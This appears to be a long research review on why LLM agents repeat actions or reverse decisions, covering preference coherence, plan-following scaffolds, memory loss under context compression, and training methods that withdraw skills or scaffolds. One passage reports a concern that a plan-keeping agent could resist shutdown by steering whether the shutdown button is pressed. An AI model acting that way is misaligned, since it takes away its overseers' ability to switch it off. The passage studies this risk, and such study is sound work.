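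Cariani wants a rule for any task, under which an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. This could be too permissive for an agent with cyclic preferences. Each switch in the settings cycle has an obvious advantage, such as easier deployment, so a low threshold would make the agent reconsider at every step. A high threshold might suppress the cycle but also keep the agent from considering a good reason to change, such as a modest risk of losing data.

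Another safeguard is to forbid the agent to return to a design it has abandoned unless it has learned something new. With three designs, it could then switch at most twice without new information, losing two cents in the money pump or sixteen steps in the coding example. This rule requires a reliable record of past decisions, and as *McClennen on Resolute Choice* points out, carrying out an earlier plan already requires memory. It also requires a definition of new information that prevents the model from counting any passing thought.

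The plan could state such conditions itself. Cohen and Levesque, in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define how committed an agent is to a goal by specifying when the agent may drop it. An entry in a plan file might be to keep the plain file unless a test shows that simultaneous saves lose data. The scaffold could run that test, so reopening the decision would no longer depend on what the model happened to prefer. But if the model can rewrite the condition, its edits can bring back the same inconsistency. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* notes that researchers have studied how agents should revise intentions much less than how they should revise beliefs.

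### Three things a model might learn

A model that behaves steadily inside a scaffold may have learned to obey any plan it receives, to make and keep plans of its own, or to prefer one design consistently. These can produce identical runs during training. They come apart when a developer changes the setup:

| What the model learned | No plan in the prompt | A bad plan in the prompt | Compares the designs two at a time |
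|---|---|---|---|
| To obey supplied plans | May go in circles | Follows it | Still gives cyclic answers |
| To make and keep plans | Writes a plan and follows it | May replace it with its own | Still gives cyclic answers |
| Settled preferences | Keeps choosing the same design | May depart from it to get the preferred design | Gives consistent answers |

Real models may well combine following supplied plans, writing their own plans, and acting on settled preferences, but developers can influence the mixture through what they vary between training runs. If the scaffold always supplies a plan, training can favor runs in which the agent followed it, but it can't directly reward writing a plan unprompted because no run includes that behavior. If the model writes its own plans, useful plans can earn more reward than useless ones, so training can reinforce planning as well as compliance. Training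 settled preferences requires tasks in which no plan determines the choice and inconsistency lowers the reward. Even then, the model might learn to write itself a plan instead.

The second view therefore has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the model learns to obey supplied plans, so it would act steadily only where someone supplies a suitable one. In the stronger version, it learns a habit of planning, which it would carry into scaffolds that have no plan file, at least while its own notes stay in the context window. Neither version requires the model's preferences to change, though Mintoff's opponents might say that a plan the model always keeps to amounts to a preference.

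Liu, Dehghan and colleagues propose rewarding agents for following advice like LivePlan's, which would make the agents more obedient. A developer could then inspect the plan and change it, but the agent might also follow a mistaken plan more faithfully.

Others train the model to do the planning. Li, Hu and Wang reward a model for planning tool calls well, and Cursor's penalty for unfinished to-do items encourages its model to carry out the plans it makes. An agent trained this way depends less on its scaffold but has more control over when the plan changes. None of these three approaches directly rewards consistent answers when the model compares options from scratch.

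A reliable habit of keeping plans could also make an agent harder to interrupt. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post about agents with gaps in their preferences, raises this concern about the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that people can switch off. One proposed solution is an agent with no preference between outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button and outcomes in which nobody does. According to the commenter, an agent that avoids losses by sticking to a plan would first pick one of these outcomes and then act as though it had always preferred it, making sure that the button was pressed or that it was not. Such an agent could resist shutdown much as an expected-utility maximizer might, although its underlying preferences still had gaps. To prevent this, training would have to teach the agent to accept changes to its plan from the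 people in charge while resisting changes that come only from its own shifting preferences.

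## The view that loops come from lost memory rather than preferences

The two views so far treat a loop as a loss that an agent with coherent preferences would avoid. A third view offers a simpler explanation, that most loops happen because the agent has lost the record of what it already did or fails to use the record it has. If so, stopping the loops reveals little about the model's preferences.

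The agent that searched a grid of servers three times and kept getting the same coordinates shows why this view is attractive. A money pump requires swaps, and this agent made none. It used two steps to get information it already had, which a ranking of outcomes could explain only if the agent wanted to see the same coordinates again. Lost memory explains the repetition easily, because an agent that doesn't know it has searched has good reason to search.

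If loops come from lost or unused records, then the training pressure calculated earlier, which comes from the reward lost to looping, trains the model to consult its records. A scaffold that rescues looping runs weakens that pressure. Whether the model prefers to keep settings in a plain file or a database is a separate question.

### Loop rates with and without compression

The most detailed evidence comes from *DeLoop*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Google and three universities. Its loop rate is the share of tasks in which an agent makes the same tool call and gets the same result more than once.

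Most of their experiments use CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. The agent can observe the state, take task-specific actions and submit an answer, which the environment checks. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had up to 30 turns on each of 300 tasks. In the standard setup, the scaffold compressed the trajectory whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and had the same model summarize everything in between. The model was told to preserve exact values, results and past actions in its summary.

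Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% with compression. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 2,048 tokens, the rate rose to 64.7%. They ran several other models on the same tasks, compressing the Gemini runs at 1,400 tokens because those were shorter:

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, compression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
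| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

These figures understate the effect on the Gemini models, since many of their runs ended before compression started. On the 139 tasks where it did start, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 61.9% of the time, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks with its full history. Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, as compression made no difference to how often it looped. With its full history, it already looped more than any other model.

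Runs with loops also failed more often. With compression, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12%. The loops may not have caused all of these extra failures, because hard tasks take more steps and so give an agent more chances to loop.

### Deleting the record of one action

Compression changes many things about a history at once, so the researchers also ran a narrower test. They took 300 histories from compressed runs, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest completed tool call and its result and one without them, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included the call and its result, and in 48.8% when they were removed.

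This is strong evidence that a lost record causes repetition, since the two versions differed in nothing else. The wording of the record mattered much less. In a related test at 150 points where the agent had looped, replacing the original text with a one-line statement of the action and its result raised repeats only from 15.3% to 17.6%. Deleting the record raised them to 43.3%, even though the researchers kept the histories the same length.

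A further test separated planning an action from having done it. It used 150 points where the agent had looped and 80 where trying again was reasonable, because an earlier call had returned something different:

| What the history contained | Chose the action, loop points | Chose the action, retry points |
|---|---|---|
| Only events before the action first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
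| The same note, plus the result the action would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| The full record | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| The full history without the record of that action | 53.3% | 64.8% |

With the full record, the model repeated itself far less at the loop points but still retried about half the time when a retry made sense, so it was at least sometimes using the record to judge whether the action was finished. A note that gave only the result suppressed both loops and useful retries.

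### Loops with the record in view

Lost memory cannot explain the 29.0% of tasks in which Qwen3-8B looped with its entire history available. In compressed runs, 25.2% of tasks (44% of those that looped) contained a repeat of a call that was still in the context word for word. In another 32.1% of tasks, the scaffold had already summarized every call that the agent repeated. The increase in looping under compression came from these tasks, while loops that repeated a call still in the context remained about as common as before.

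Better records helped less than one might expect. The agent still looped in 52.0 to 62.7% of tasks when its summary included a ledger of attempted actions, a trace of every call or a warning about past actions. Two systems designed to compress text more carefully lowered the rate to about 46%.

The view therefore depends heavily on its second clause, that the agent fails to use a record it has. This clause is harder to test than the first because almost any repeat with the record in view could count as a failure to use it, including one that a preference caused. Some of these failures may occur because the earlier action is far back in the context. Right after an action, Qwen3-8B repeated it in 4.9% of samples at the loop points, but by the time it looped, the rate had risen to 16.5% with the record still there. This resembles the context rot that Anthropic describes.

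A robotics experiment is even harder to explain by lost memory. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, used a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, some of which block others. The agent had 20 steps to work out the order of moves and release one particular part. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received an exact description of each part's position and succeeded in 23.3% of trials. When the researchers randomly misreported the outcomes of 40% of its moves, the success rate was about 2.85 times as high, and the agent was about 26% less likely to repeat sequences of three or more moves.

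If the loops came only from missing information, false information should have made them worse. Zenkri and Brock suggest that the errors helped by breaking the repetition. A false report changes the text the model responds to, so the model may choose a different move. The evidence is limited to 30 trials at each noise level with a 2024 model, and the link between fewer loops and more success is a correlation. Randomness does not always help. *DeLoop* reports that Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3% when its choice of words was made more random.

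### A blocker that leaves the model unchanged

The same study tested a scaffold that refused to run any exact repeat of an earlier call and instead returned the earlier result with a warning. Measured only on calls that ran, the loop rate fell from 57.3% to 5.7%.

The model's choices, however, changed little. In 71.3% of tasks it proposed a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Such proposals fell only slightly, from 5.29 to 4.77 per task. The agent took about as many steps and succeeded about as often (25.3% with the blocker, 25.1% without). It used slightly more tokens because it still wrote out every call that the scaffold refused.

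| Qwen3-8B with compression | Tasks with a repeat proposal | Tasks with an executed loop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 69.8% | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 71.3% | 5.7% | 25.3% |

Here the scaffold substitutes for a tendency that the model lacks. A developer who saw only the executed calls would think the problem was nearly gone, but it would return as soon as someone removed the blocker.

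The researchers did no training in this test, and the model had the same weights with and without the blocker. The nearly unchanged proposals are therefore no evidence that using scaffolds during training weakens the pressure against looping. Testing that would require training two copies of the model on the same tasks, one with the blocker and one without, and then counting repeat proposals from both copies with the blocker removed.

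### Training a model on its own loops

*DeLoop* is also the name of a training method that uses the agent's own loops as examples. It pairs a looping action, treated as the wrong choice, with a right choice from later in the same run. The right choice is the first later action that is a different call and not a loop. Both actions are paired with the history just before the repeat. In the server example, the agent eventually marked the server as visited, so the pair contrasts that step with the repeated search. If the agent never escapes the loop, the method makes no pair.

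Building a pair doesn't require knowing whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of them with direct preference optimization. "Preference" in that name refers to which of two outputs the training should favor, not to anything the model wants. For the right choice *y*⁺ and the wrong choice *y*⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]),

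where π is the probability that the model in training gives an action, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and β was 0.05. The loss falls as the right choice gains probability relative to the wrong one.

Training cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%. Its success rate barely changed (25.1% to 25.9%), but Qwen3-14B's rose from 45.1% to 52.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.7% to 44.8%. These two larger models had loop rates of about 12 to 13%. Training Qwen3-8B only on CodeGym pairs also cut its loop rate in web research from 22.4% to 6.4%.

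Both sides of the pair mattered, since imitating only the right choices left a loop rate of 37.7%. The researchers also tried training on pairs of random actions from the agent's runs. They tested this on a separate set of tasks, where the untrained model looped 66.1% of the time. After about 500 training updates, the random pairs left the rate at 69.5%, while about a thousand loop pairs cut it to 9.4%. The reinforcement learning penalty on each repeated call, described in a previous section, gave a loop rate of 15.0%. With a single loop-related reward for the whole episode instead, the agent still looped in 47.3% of tasks. This fits the earlier point that trajectory-level scores give a model little information about single steps.

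The training did more to suppress repeats than to teach recoveries. In one logged run, the looping action's average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6, and the recovery's fell from −44.0 to −51.1. When the researchers put the trained model back at 250 loop points, it repeated the looping action in 6.0% of cases instead of 15.6%. It was no more likely to choose the recovery from the original run, but it submitted an answer in 24.0% of cases instead of 3.6%.

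This points to a problem with using the loop rate as a measure of progress: an agent that does nothing never loops. The researchers state the problem formally. Suppose that, whenever the agent acts after compression, the chance that it is repeating itself is at least δ. If it makes at most ε looping actions per task on average, then

average number of actions after compression ≤ ε/δ.

With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, for example, the agent can take only two such actions per task. To loop less without taking fewer actions, it has to get better at telling repeats from new actions, which lowers δ. Without this improvement, a more aggressive training setting cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

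The standard version also shortened runs, from 15.0 steps to 4.67, but shorter runs do not account for the whole improvement. Among steps six to ten of a run, the share that were loops fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. These figures may compare somewhat different tasks, since training changed which runs lasted that long. A comparison on matched tasks avoids this problem. On 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, both agents succeeded 30.1% of the time, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps and the untrained agent took 13.0.

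Another side effect of training against repetition was that the model became less likely to carry out actions it had planned but not yet taken, which matters for agents that follow plans. When the history contained only a note that the agent had proposed an action, the untrained model took that action in 73.9% of samples at the loop points, compared with 41.0% for the trained model.

These results support the view that most exact loops have little to do with preferences. The training used examples of repeated calls, with no examples of choices between outcomes the model might value, and it removed about nine-tenths of looping runs. But nobody measured the model's preferences before and after the training, so they may have changed too.

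### Separating a lost record from a change of preference

The researchers also counted a pattern that looks more like a reversal, in which the agent calls a tool with one set of arguments, then another, then the first again, within three calls. This pattern appeared in 3.3% of Qwen3-8B's tasks with the full history and 3.4% with compression, whereas exact loops became 3.8 times as common per action under compression. The alternation may therefore have a different cause, but about ten tasks in 300 are too few to say much.

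We can't infer from the 3.3% that agents rarely reverse their preferences. CodeGym tasks have correct answers, so an agent rarely has to choose between designs with different strengths. The measure also requires identical arguments and a return within three calls, so it would miss the settings cycle, in which each rewrite takes several steps and uses new code. It would count some sensible behavior too, such as checking one cell of a grid, then its neighbor, then the first cell again.

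The experiment with deleted records suggests a better test. Suppose a coding agent has just decided to move the settings back to the plain file. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Make two versions of the history, equal in length. One records which designs the agent tried and why it left each one, and the other has filler text in place of that record.
2. Sample the agent's next action many times from both versions and count how often it reverses its decision.
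3. In fresh contexts without any history, have the model choose between the designs two at a time, many times for each pair and in both orders.

The third step is necessary because a record can prevent a reversal in two ways. It can remind an agent of a decision it had forgotten, or it can lead an agent with cyclic preferences to keep a decision it would otherwise undo, as in resolute choice. Both agents would reverse less often with the record, so only their fresh choices would distinguish them.

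| Cause of the reversal | With the record restored | Choices in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost record | Reversals mostly stop | One consistent ranking |
| Record available but unused | Reversals continue | One consistent ranking |
| Cyclic preferences | Reversals continue, unless the agent treats the record as binding | A cycle among the majority choices |
| Preferences that depend on wording | Reversals vary with how the record is phrased | The ranking changes with the prompt |

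The test needs many samples because a model's answers vary. With a hundred samples per pair, a 60% majority is only two standard errors from an even split, so a cycle built from three such majorities could easily arise by chance.

The record experiments cover the first two steps for repeated tool calls, and studies of stated preferences cover the third for other kinds of choices. Running all three steps on the same model and the same designs would show whether a coding agent's reversals come from forgetting.

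### How consistent models' choices are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known study of whether models' stated preferences are coherent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and required each model to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

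They then checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. The share fell steadily as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest models.

The researchers also fitted a utility to each outcome. Their formula treats the value of outcome *x* as a random quantity with average μₓ and variance σₓ²:

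P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is above one-half exactly when *x* has the higher average, so the majority choices in this formula can never form a cycle, although single answers can. Suppose that three outcomes have equal variances and that each beats the next 90% of the time. The first then beats the third about 99.5% of the time, and a single round of three answers forms a cycle about 1.4% of the time. A cycle rate near 1% is therefore what one might see from a model with a consistent ranking and some noise. It does not rule out real cycles among a few outcomes, since 500 outcomes make more than 20 million sets of three.

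The answer format limits what the result shows about completeness. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a gap like the one in Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers in larger models as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice can make a gap look like a weak preference.

Later studies found similar consistency with other methods. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five leading models compare 72 entities two at a time and separately rank 36 of them in a single answer. The rankings derived from the comparisons had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with the direct rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to the choices of seven models in four areas, including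 countries and political policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

Other settings produced less orderly results. Slama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mikaelson and others that posed trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that most models lacked a unified set of preferences. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models acting as travel agents made choices that fit a standard economic model, but changes to the prompt could strongly shift the preferences those choices implied. Such shifts matter for agents because their prompt changes at every step. A model might rank three designs consistently in any one context and still switch between them as its history grows.

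Strict cycles seem too rare in stated choices to be a likely cause of most loops. But the outcomes in these studies differ from design decisions in code, where each option may be best in a different way, so strict cycles could still explain the settings example.

### Whether stated choices predict what agents do

Consistent answers matter to this debate only if they are related to behavior. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection when they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

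Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences were strongly connected to their advice but had almost no connection to their task performance. All five models recommended donations to the entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often when a question involved entities they liked less. When a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, while another showed signs of the opposite. The researchers found no effect of preferences on performance in complex agent tasks.

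Zhou and Ackerman tested the same link in writing tasks. They told a model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low among the model's own preferences. Judges who did not know which was which favored the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt directly appealed for effort, judges favored the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work when asked to.

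A model's choices in a task may also reflect preferences that it does not report. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four model configurations medical cases and separately elicited a probability of disease and a decision. They then worked out which penalties for wrong diagnoses would best explain the decisions. For example, if a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm and the model cannot defer, it should diagnose the disease whenever the probability exceeds 20%. Many of the models were fairly, though not fully, consistent by this standard, but they did poorly at describing the penalties that their own decisions implied.

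Measuring beliefs separately from preferences matters for loops too. An agent that repeats a search may have unusual preferences or be mistaken about what it has done, just as a model that makes an odd diagnosis may have unusual preferences or a mistaken estimate of the probability. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third possibility, that a model with correct beliefs acts imperfectly on its preferences. In the paper's strategic games, models favored their own payoff more than their answers to direct questions had suggested. Estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted the models' choices better on most measures than assuming near-perfect decisions.

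Some repetition does carry information about preferences. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send a small Bitcoin payment with a tool that always failed. The error messages cited network congestion and often recommended trying again. The researchers counted how many times each model tried before it gave up, and separately asked it how much it would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between number of attempts and stated preference was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gemini could choose the recipient, it was still trying at the 300-turn limit in 68% of runs, after about 149 attempts.

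Lost memory is unlikely to explain this, since no scaffold compressed the agents' histories and forgetting would not make a model more persistent for recipients it liked. The finding seems to conflict with the null results on agent tasks and writing. The results may differ because the payment was itself the preferred outcome, whereas the essay could lead to that outcome only by winning a competition.

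However, persistence of this kind reflects how strongly a model favors an outcome, and an agent that tries 149 times to pay a recipient it likes may still have coherent preferences. A repetition detector that blocked the payment call after a few attempts would save those steps, but it could also hide from the developer that the model tries harder for some recipients than for others.

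## Whether success with outside support trains the unaided model

The *DeLoop* study tested its blocker without training the model. The two views about training make different predictions about a model that is rewarded for work done with support and then has to work without it. If support weakens the pressure toward coherence, the model should do worse alone than one that never had support. If support teaches a habit of planning, the model should do at least as well. A poor result wouldn't show why the model depends on support, because a model that had learned only to obey supplied plans would also do badly alone. A good result would be more informative, because it would count against the claim that support prevents learning.

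Most of the experiments use skills, which are written procedures placed in the model's context. For the household tasks in ALFWorld, one skill tells the agent to search every plausible container once before returning to any, which resembles a repetition detector. Another sets a fixed order for cleaning tasks: find the object, clean it at the sink, carry it to its destination and put it down. A skill for cooling tasks forbids putting the object in its final place before cooling it.

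These skills stand in for plans and checks, but they are only advice and cannot block a call or force a new plan. The experiments also do not measure preferences. Each task has a set goal, such as putting a heated cup in the refrigerator, so the results don't indicate whether an agent would rank three software designs consistently. The models are small, mostly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the tasks are mainly household chores and online shopping.

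### The internalization gap

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLC*, define a measure of how much a model still depends on a skill. For a task *x*, it is

Δ(*x*) = E[*R* | *x*, with the skill] − E[*R* | *x*, without the skill],

where *R* is the reward and E is the average over the model's runs. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, this internalization gap is the success rate with support minus the success rate without it. For example:

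Before training: 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30
After training: 0.85 − 0.85 = 0

A positive gap means that the model still benefits from the skill. A gap of zero is harder to interpret. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studies when a deployed skill can be retired, points out that the gap is near zero both when the model has absorbed a skill and when neither the model nor the skill is adequate for the task. For example, the gap is zero if the success rate is 0.10 both with and without the skill. The gap therefore has to be read together with the unaided success rate.

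Testing the two views also requires a third number, the success rate of a model trained without support from the start. A model with a large gap can still do better alone than if it had trained without support.

### Keeping support to the end or withdrawing it

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning while withdrawing skills on a schedule. For ALFWorld, they had six skill files and allowed up to six in the first stage of training, three in the second and none in the third. Every ten updates, they compared the model's success with and without skills on tasks matched to each file. They dropped the files that no longer helped and kept the most useful of the rest, up to the limit.

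Early in training, the skill files helped the model little because it had not yet learned to follow them. Their benefit then grew, but it shrank again as the researchers withdrew the files and the model apparently learned to work without them.

The most important comparison varied the schedule for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Skill files allowed in each stage | Success with skills | Success without skills | Gap in points |
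|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% | 13.3 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3% | 87.9% | −1.6 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% | −0.8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Not reported | 78.9% | Not reported |

With the skills in the prompt, the model that had kept them throughout training did almost as well as the one that had lost them in stages, so a developer who tested both only this way would see little difference. Without the skills, the model that had kept them fell to 72.6%, 6.3 points below the model that never had any. This is the strongest evidence here that support can hide a weakness from training.

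Nearly all of the loss came from two kinds of task. Success at heating an object fell from 95.2% to 25.8%, and success at cooling one fell from 74.1% to 36.7%. The model that never had skills scored 63.6% on heating and 83.2% on cooling. But constant support left the model better off alone on tasks that involved moving two objects (85.7%, compared with 61.1%) and on cleaning (100%, compared with 80.1%). The model may have relied on the prompt for the steps that involve a microwave or refrigerator, but this does not fully explain the pattern, because cleaning has a similar sequence of steps.

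Withdrawing support sometimes gave poor results. The five-stage schedule nearly eliminated the gap, but the model succeeded less often than the one that never had skills. When Lu and colleagues chose at random which files to keep, the model succeeded 62.9% of the time on its own, with a gap of 13.7 points.

They report no margins of error, but Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, later ran SKILL0 three times at each of two model sizes and found standard deviations of three to five points on ALFWorld. With SKILL0, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 78.1% unaided, compared with 71.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning without skills. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 57.6% with SKILL0, compared with 67.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

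### Rewarding success without support

Lin and colleagues explain why ordinary training can leave a model dependent on outside support. Within one update, every run of a task has the same kind of prompt. Suppose all eight prompts include the skill and five runs succeed. Some of those five might have succeeded without the skill, while others needed it, but all get the same advantage. The update has no unaided run to compare them with. They call this "internalization blindness". Repetition detectors create a similar problem when they rescue looping runs.

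Their method, SKILLC, runs each task both with and without the skill and calculates the advantage as

advantage = *A*(all runs) + 0.4 × (*A*(same condition) ± *C*).

The first term compares a run with all the others. The second compares it only with runs of the same type, supported or unaided. When the gap is positive, *C* is proportional to it, and the method adds *C* for unaided runs and subtracts *C* for supported ones.

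Suppose three of four supported runs succeed and one of four unaided runs does. Compared with all eight runs, every success has an advantage of +1. Compared only with the four runs in its own group, the unaided success scores 1.73 because success there is rare, and each supported success scores 0.58. The gap in success rates is 0.5. If *C* equals the gap, the unaided success gets a final advantage of 1.89 and each supported success gets 1.03. A failure is penalized less in an unaided run (−1.03) than in a supported one (−1.89). As the gap closes, *C* shrinks to zero, and the method reduces the share of supported runs and eventually retires the skill.

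Lin and colleagues compared this with SKILL0 on a model with 7 billion parameters, averaging five runs of each method. Neither model had skills during the test:

| ALFWorld task | SKILL0 | SKILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Clean an object | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Heat an object | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Cool an object | 88.9% | 100.0% |
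| Move two objects | 55.5% | 88.9% |
| Average | 85.9% | 90.6% |

SKILLC also did better on WebShop (74.0%, compared with 70.9%), a simulated store where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. It did worse on moving one object and on examining an object under a lamp. According to Lin and colleagues, such losses occur on tasks that the model already performs well, because the measured gap there is small and noisy and the method can retire a skill too early.

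Removing paired runs from the method lowered the average to 87.3%. With pairs but a single comparison across all runs, the average was 88.4%. Fixing the supported share at half, instead of letting it shrink, lowered the average by only 0.8 points. Having unaided runs to learn from therefore seems to matter more than gradually reducing the supported ones.

The comparison does not show that the model needed skills at all. In the same results, GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores single steps as well as whole runs, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld without them.

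*SIRI* (He, Li et al., 2026) started from GiGPO and had the agent write skills based on its own successes. After a training phase that paired runs with and without these skills, the agent succeeded on 80.5% of WebShop tasks with them but only 71.9% without them. GiGPO alone had reached 72.8%, so the model had learned almost nothing from the skills that it could use unaided. This may be because the update compared supported and unaided runs in one group, as in the weaker version of SKILLC.

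A further training phase closed the gap, raising unaided success to 81.3%. The researchers trained the model to choose, without a skill in its prompt, the actions that the agent had chosen with one. They used only tasks on which the skill had raised the reward, and gave more weight to actions with a higher advantage.

### Learning while the skills stay in place

Shi and colleagues tested constant support more directly. They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 ALFWorld tasks, one with ten short rules always in its prompt and the other with none. They then tested both on 16 new tasks without the rules. The copy trained with the rules succeeded 23.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the other. With the rules back in its prompt, the copy trained with them succeeded 34.4% of the time.

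The model had therefore learned from its supported runs but still depended on the support. Its success rate was 11.4 points lower without support, but still 5.3 points higher than that of the copy that never had rules. This result does not fit a simple claim that support prevents learning, but the evidence is weak. Across five repetitions, the two unaided success rates had spreads of 6.4 and 7.9 points. If those are standard deviations, the difference between the copies is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.6 points.

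The researchers also took 24 successful runs that the original model had produced with rules and measured how likely each trained copy was to produce the same text without the rules. The copy trained with rules gave a typical token a probability of about 55%, compared with 53% for the other copy. One would expect this if the copy trained with rules had learned some of the guidance, but the runs came from only two household scenes.

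Support can help a weak model learn because group comparisons need both successes and failures. If each of *n* runs succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one of each is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With eight runs, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 15% when *p* is 0.02, 99% when *p* is 0.5, and 34% when *p* is 0.95. In one task, the agent had to heat a cup and return it to the refrigerator. Without skills, it repeatedly took the cup out and put it back in all eight runs, so every run failed and none had an advantage over the others. With skills, it reached the microwave and succeeded in two of eight runs, which gave training something to reinforce. The earlier calculation for long tasks showed the same effect.

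Too much help can also remove the contrast between successful and failed runs. On a potato-cleaning task, the model succeeded in seven of eight runs with a large fixed library of skills and in four of eight with a smaller set, so the smaller set gave training more to compare. Starting training with the large library also produced a weaker final model, which scored 70.2% without skills, compared with 80.7% for the model that started with none.

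PATS, the training method that Shi and colleagues propose, adjusts how much help the model gets based on how often it succeeds. In the version for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it adds skills for a type of task when the success rate is below 30%, revises them between 30% and 85%, and removes redundant ones above 85%. After training, the model succeeded on 80.7% of ALFWorld tasks without skills and 79.1% with them. The same starting model trained without skills reached 73.6%.

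In the same experiment, the model's loop rate without skills in the prompt fell from 11.3% at the start of training to 1.1% after 40 updates. So a model can lose much of its tendency to repeat itself while training with support. But this was a mild test of the view that support weakens the pressure, because the skills did little to prevent loops. After ten updates, the loop rate was 9.7% with skills and 9.0% without.

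### Removing parts of a working scaffold

In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) withdrew the kinds of support that the two views are about. Their agents answered questions about large codebases in four setups. The first provided only tools and basic safeguards. The second added recent history, a progress ledger and a repetition detector. The third also divided the work into locating code, reading it, connecting the evidence and answering. The fourth, the full scaffold, also checked draft answers and could send the agent back for more evidence.

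The researchers used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on runs by GPT-5.5, and a judging model scored its answers out of 100:

| Training | Score with full scaffold | Score with tools only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 59.9 | 6.9 |
| Plain imitation of full-scaffold runs | 62.2 | 16.5 | 45.7 |
| Imitation with the scaffold's judgments written out | 75.7 | 72.0 | 3.7 |
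| The same, then runs with progressively less support | 76.5 | 77.0 | −0.6 |

Plain imitation left the model almost useless without the scaffold. In a successful run, the agent might search for more evidence because the checker had rejected its draft. Imitating that run teaches the model to search after a rejection, but not to judge for itself that a draft is weak. The better version also trained the model to write out such judgments. Later training used runs by GPT-5.5 with fewer layers of scaffold.

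However, dependence on the scaffold does not explain the whole collapse. A model trained by plain imitation of tools-only runs scored just 32.5 when tested with tools only, so this training did harm even when the setup stayed the same. The better version also divided and weighted the training text differently.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues removed the scaffold's cues from the prompt and measured how well the model could predict when to stop and when to continue. Its score rose from 64.4 out of 100 before the gradual withdrawal to 87.8 after all three stages. The prompt still contained GPT-5.5-style reference reasoning, so the model did not have to make this judgment unaided.

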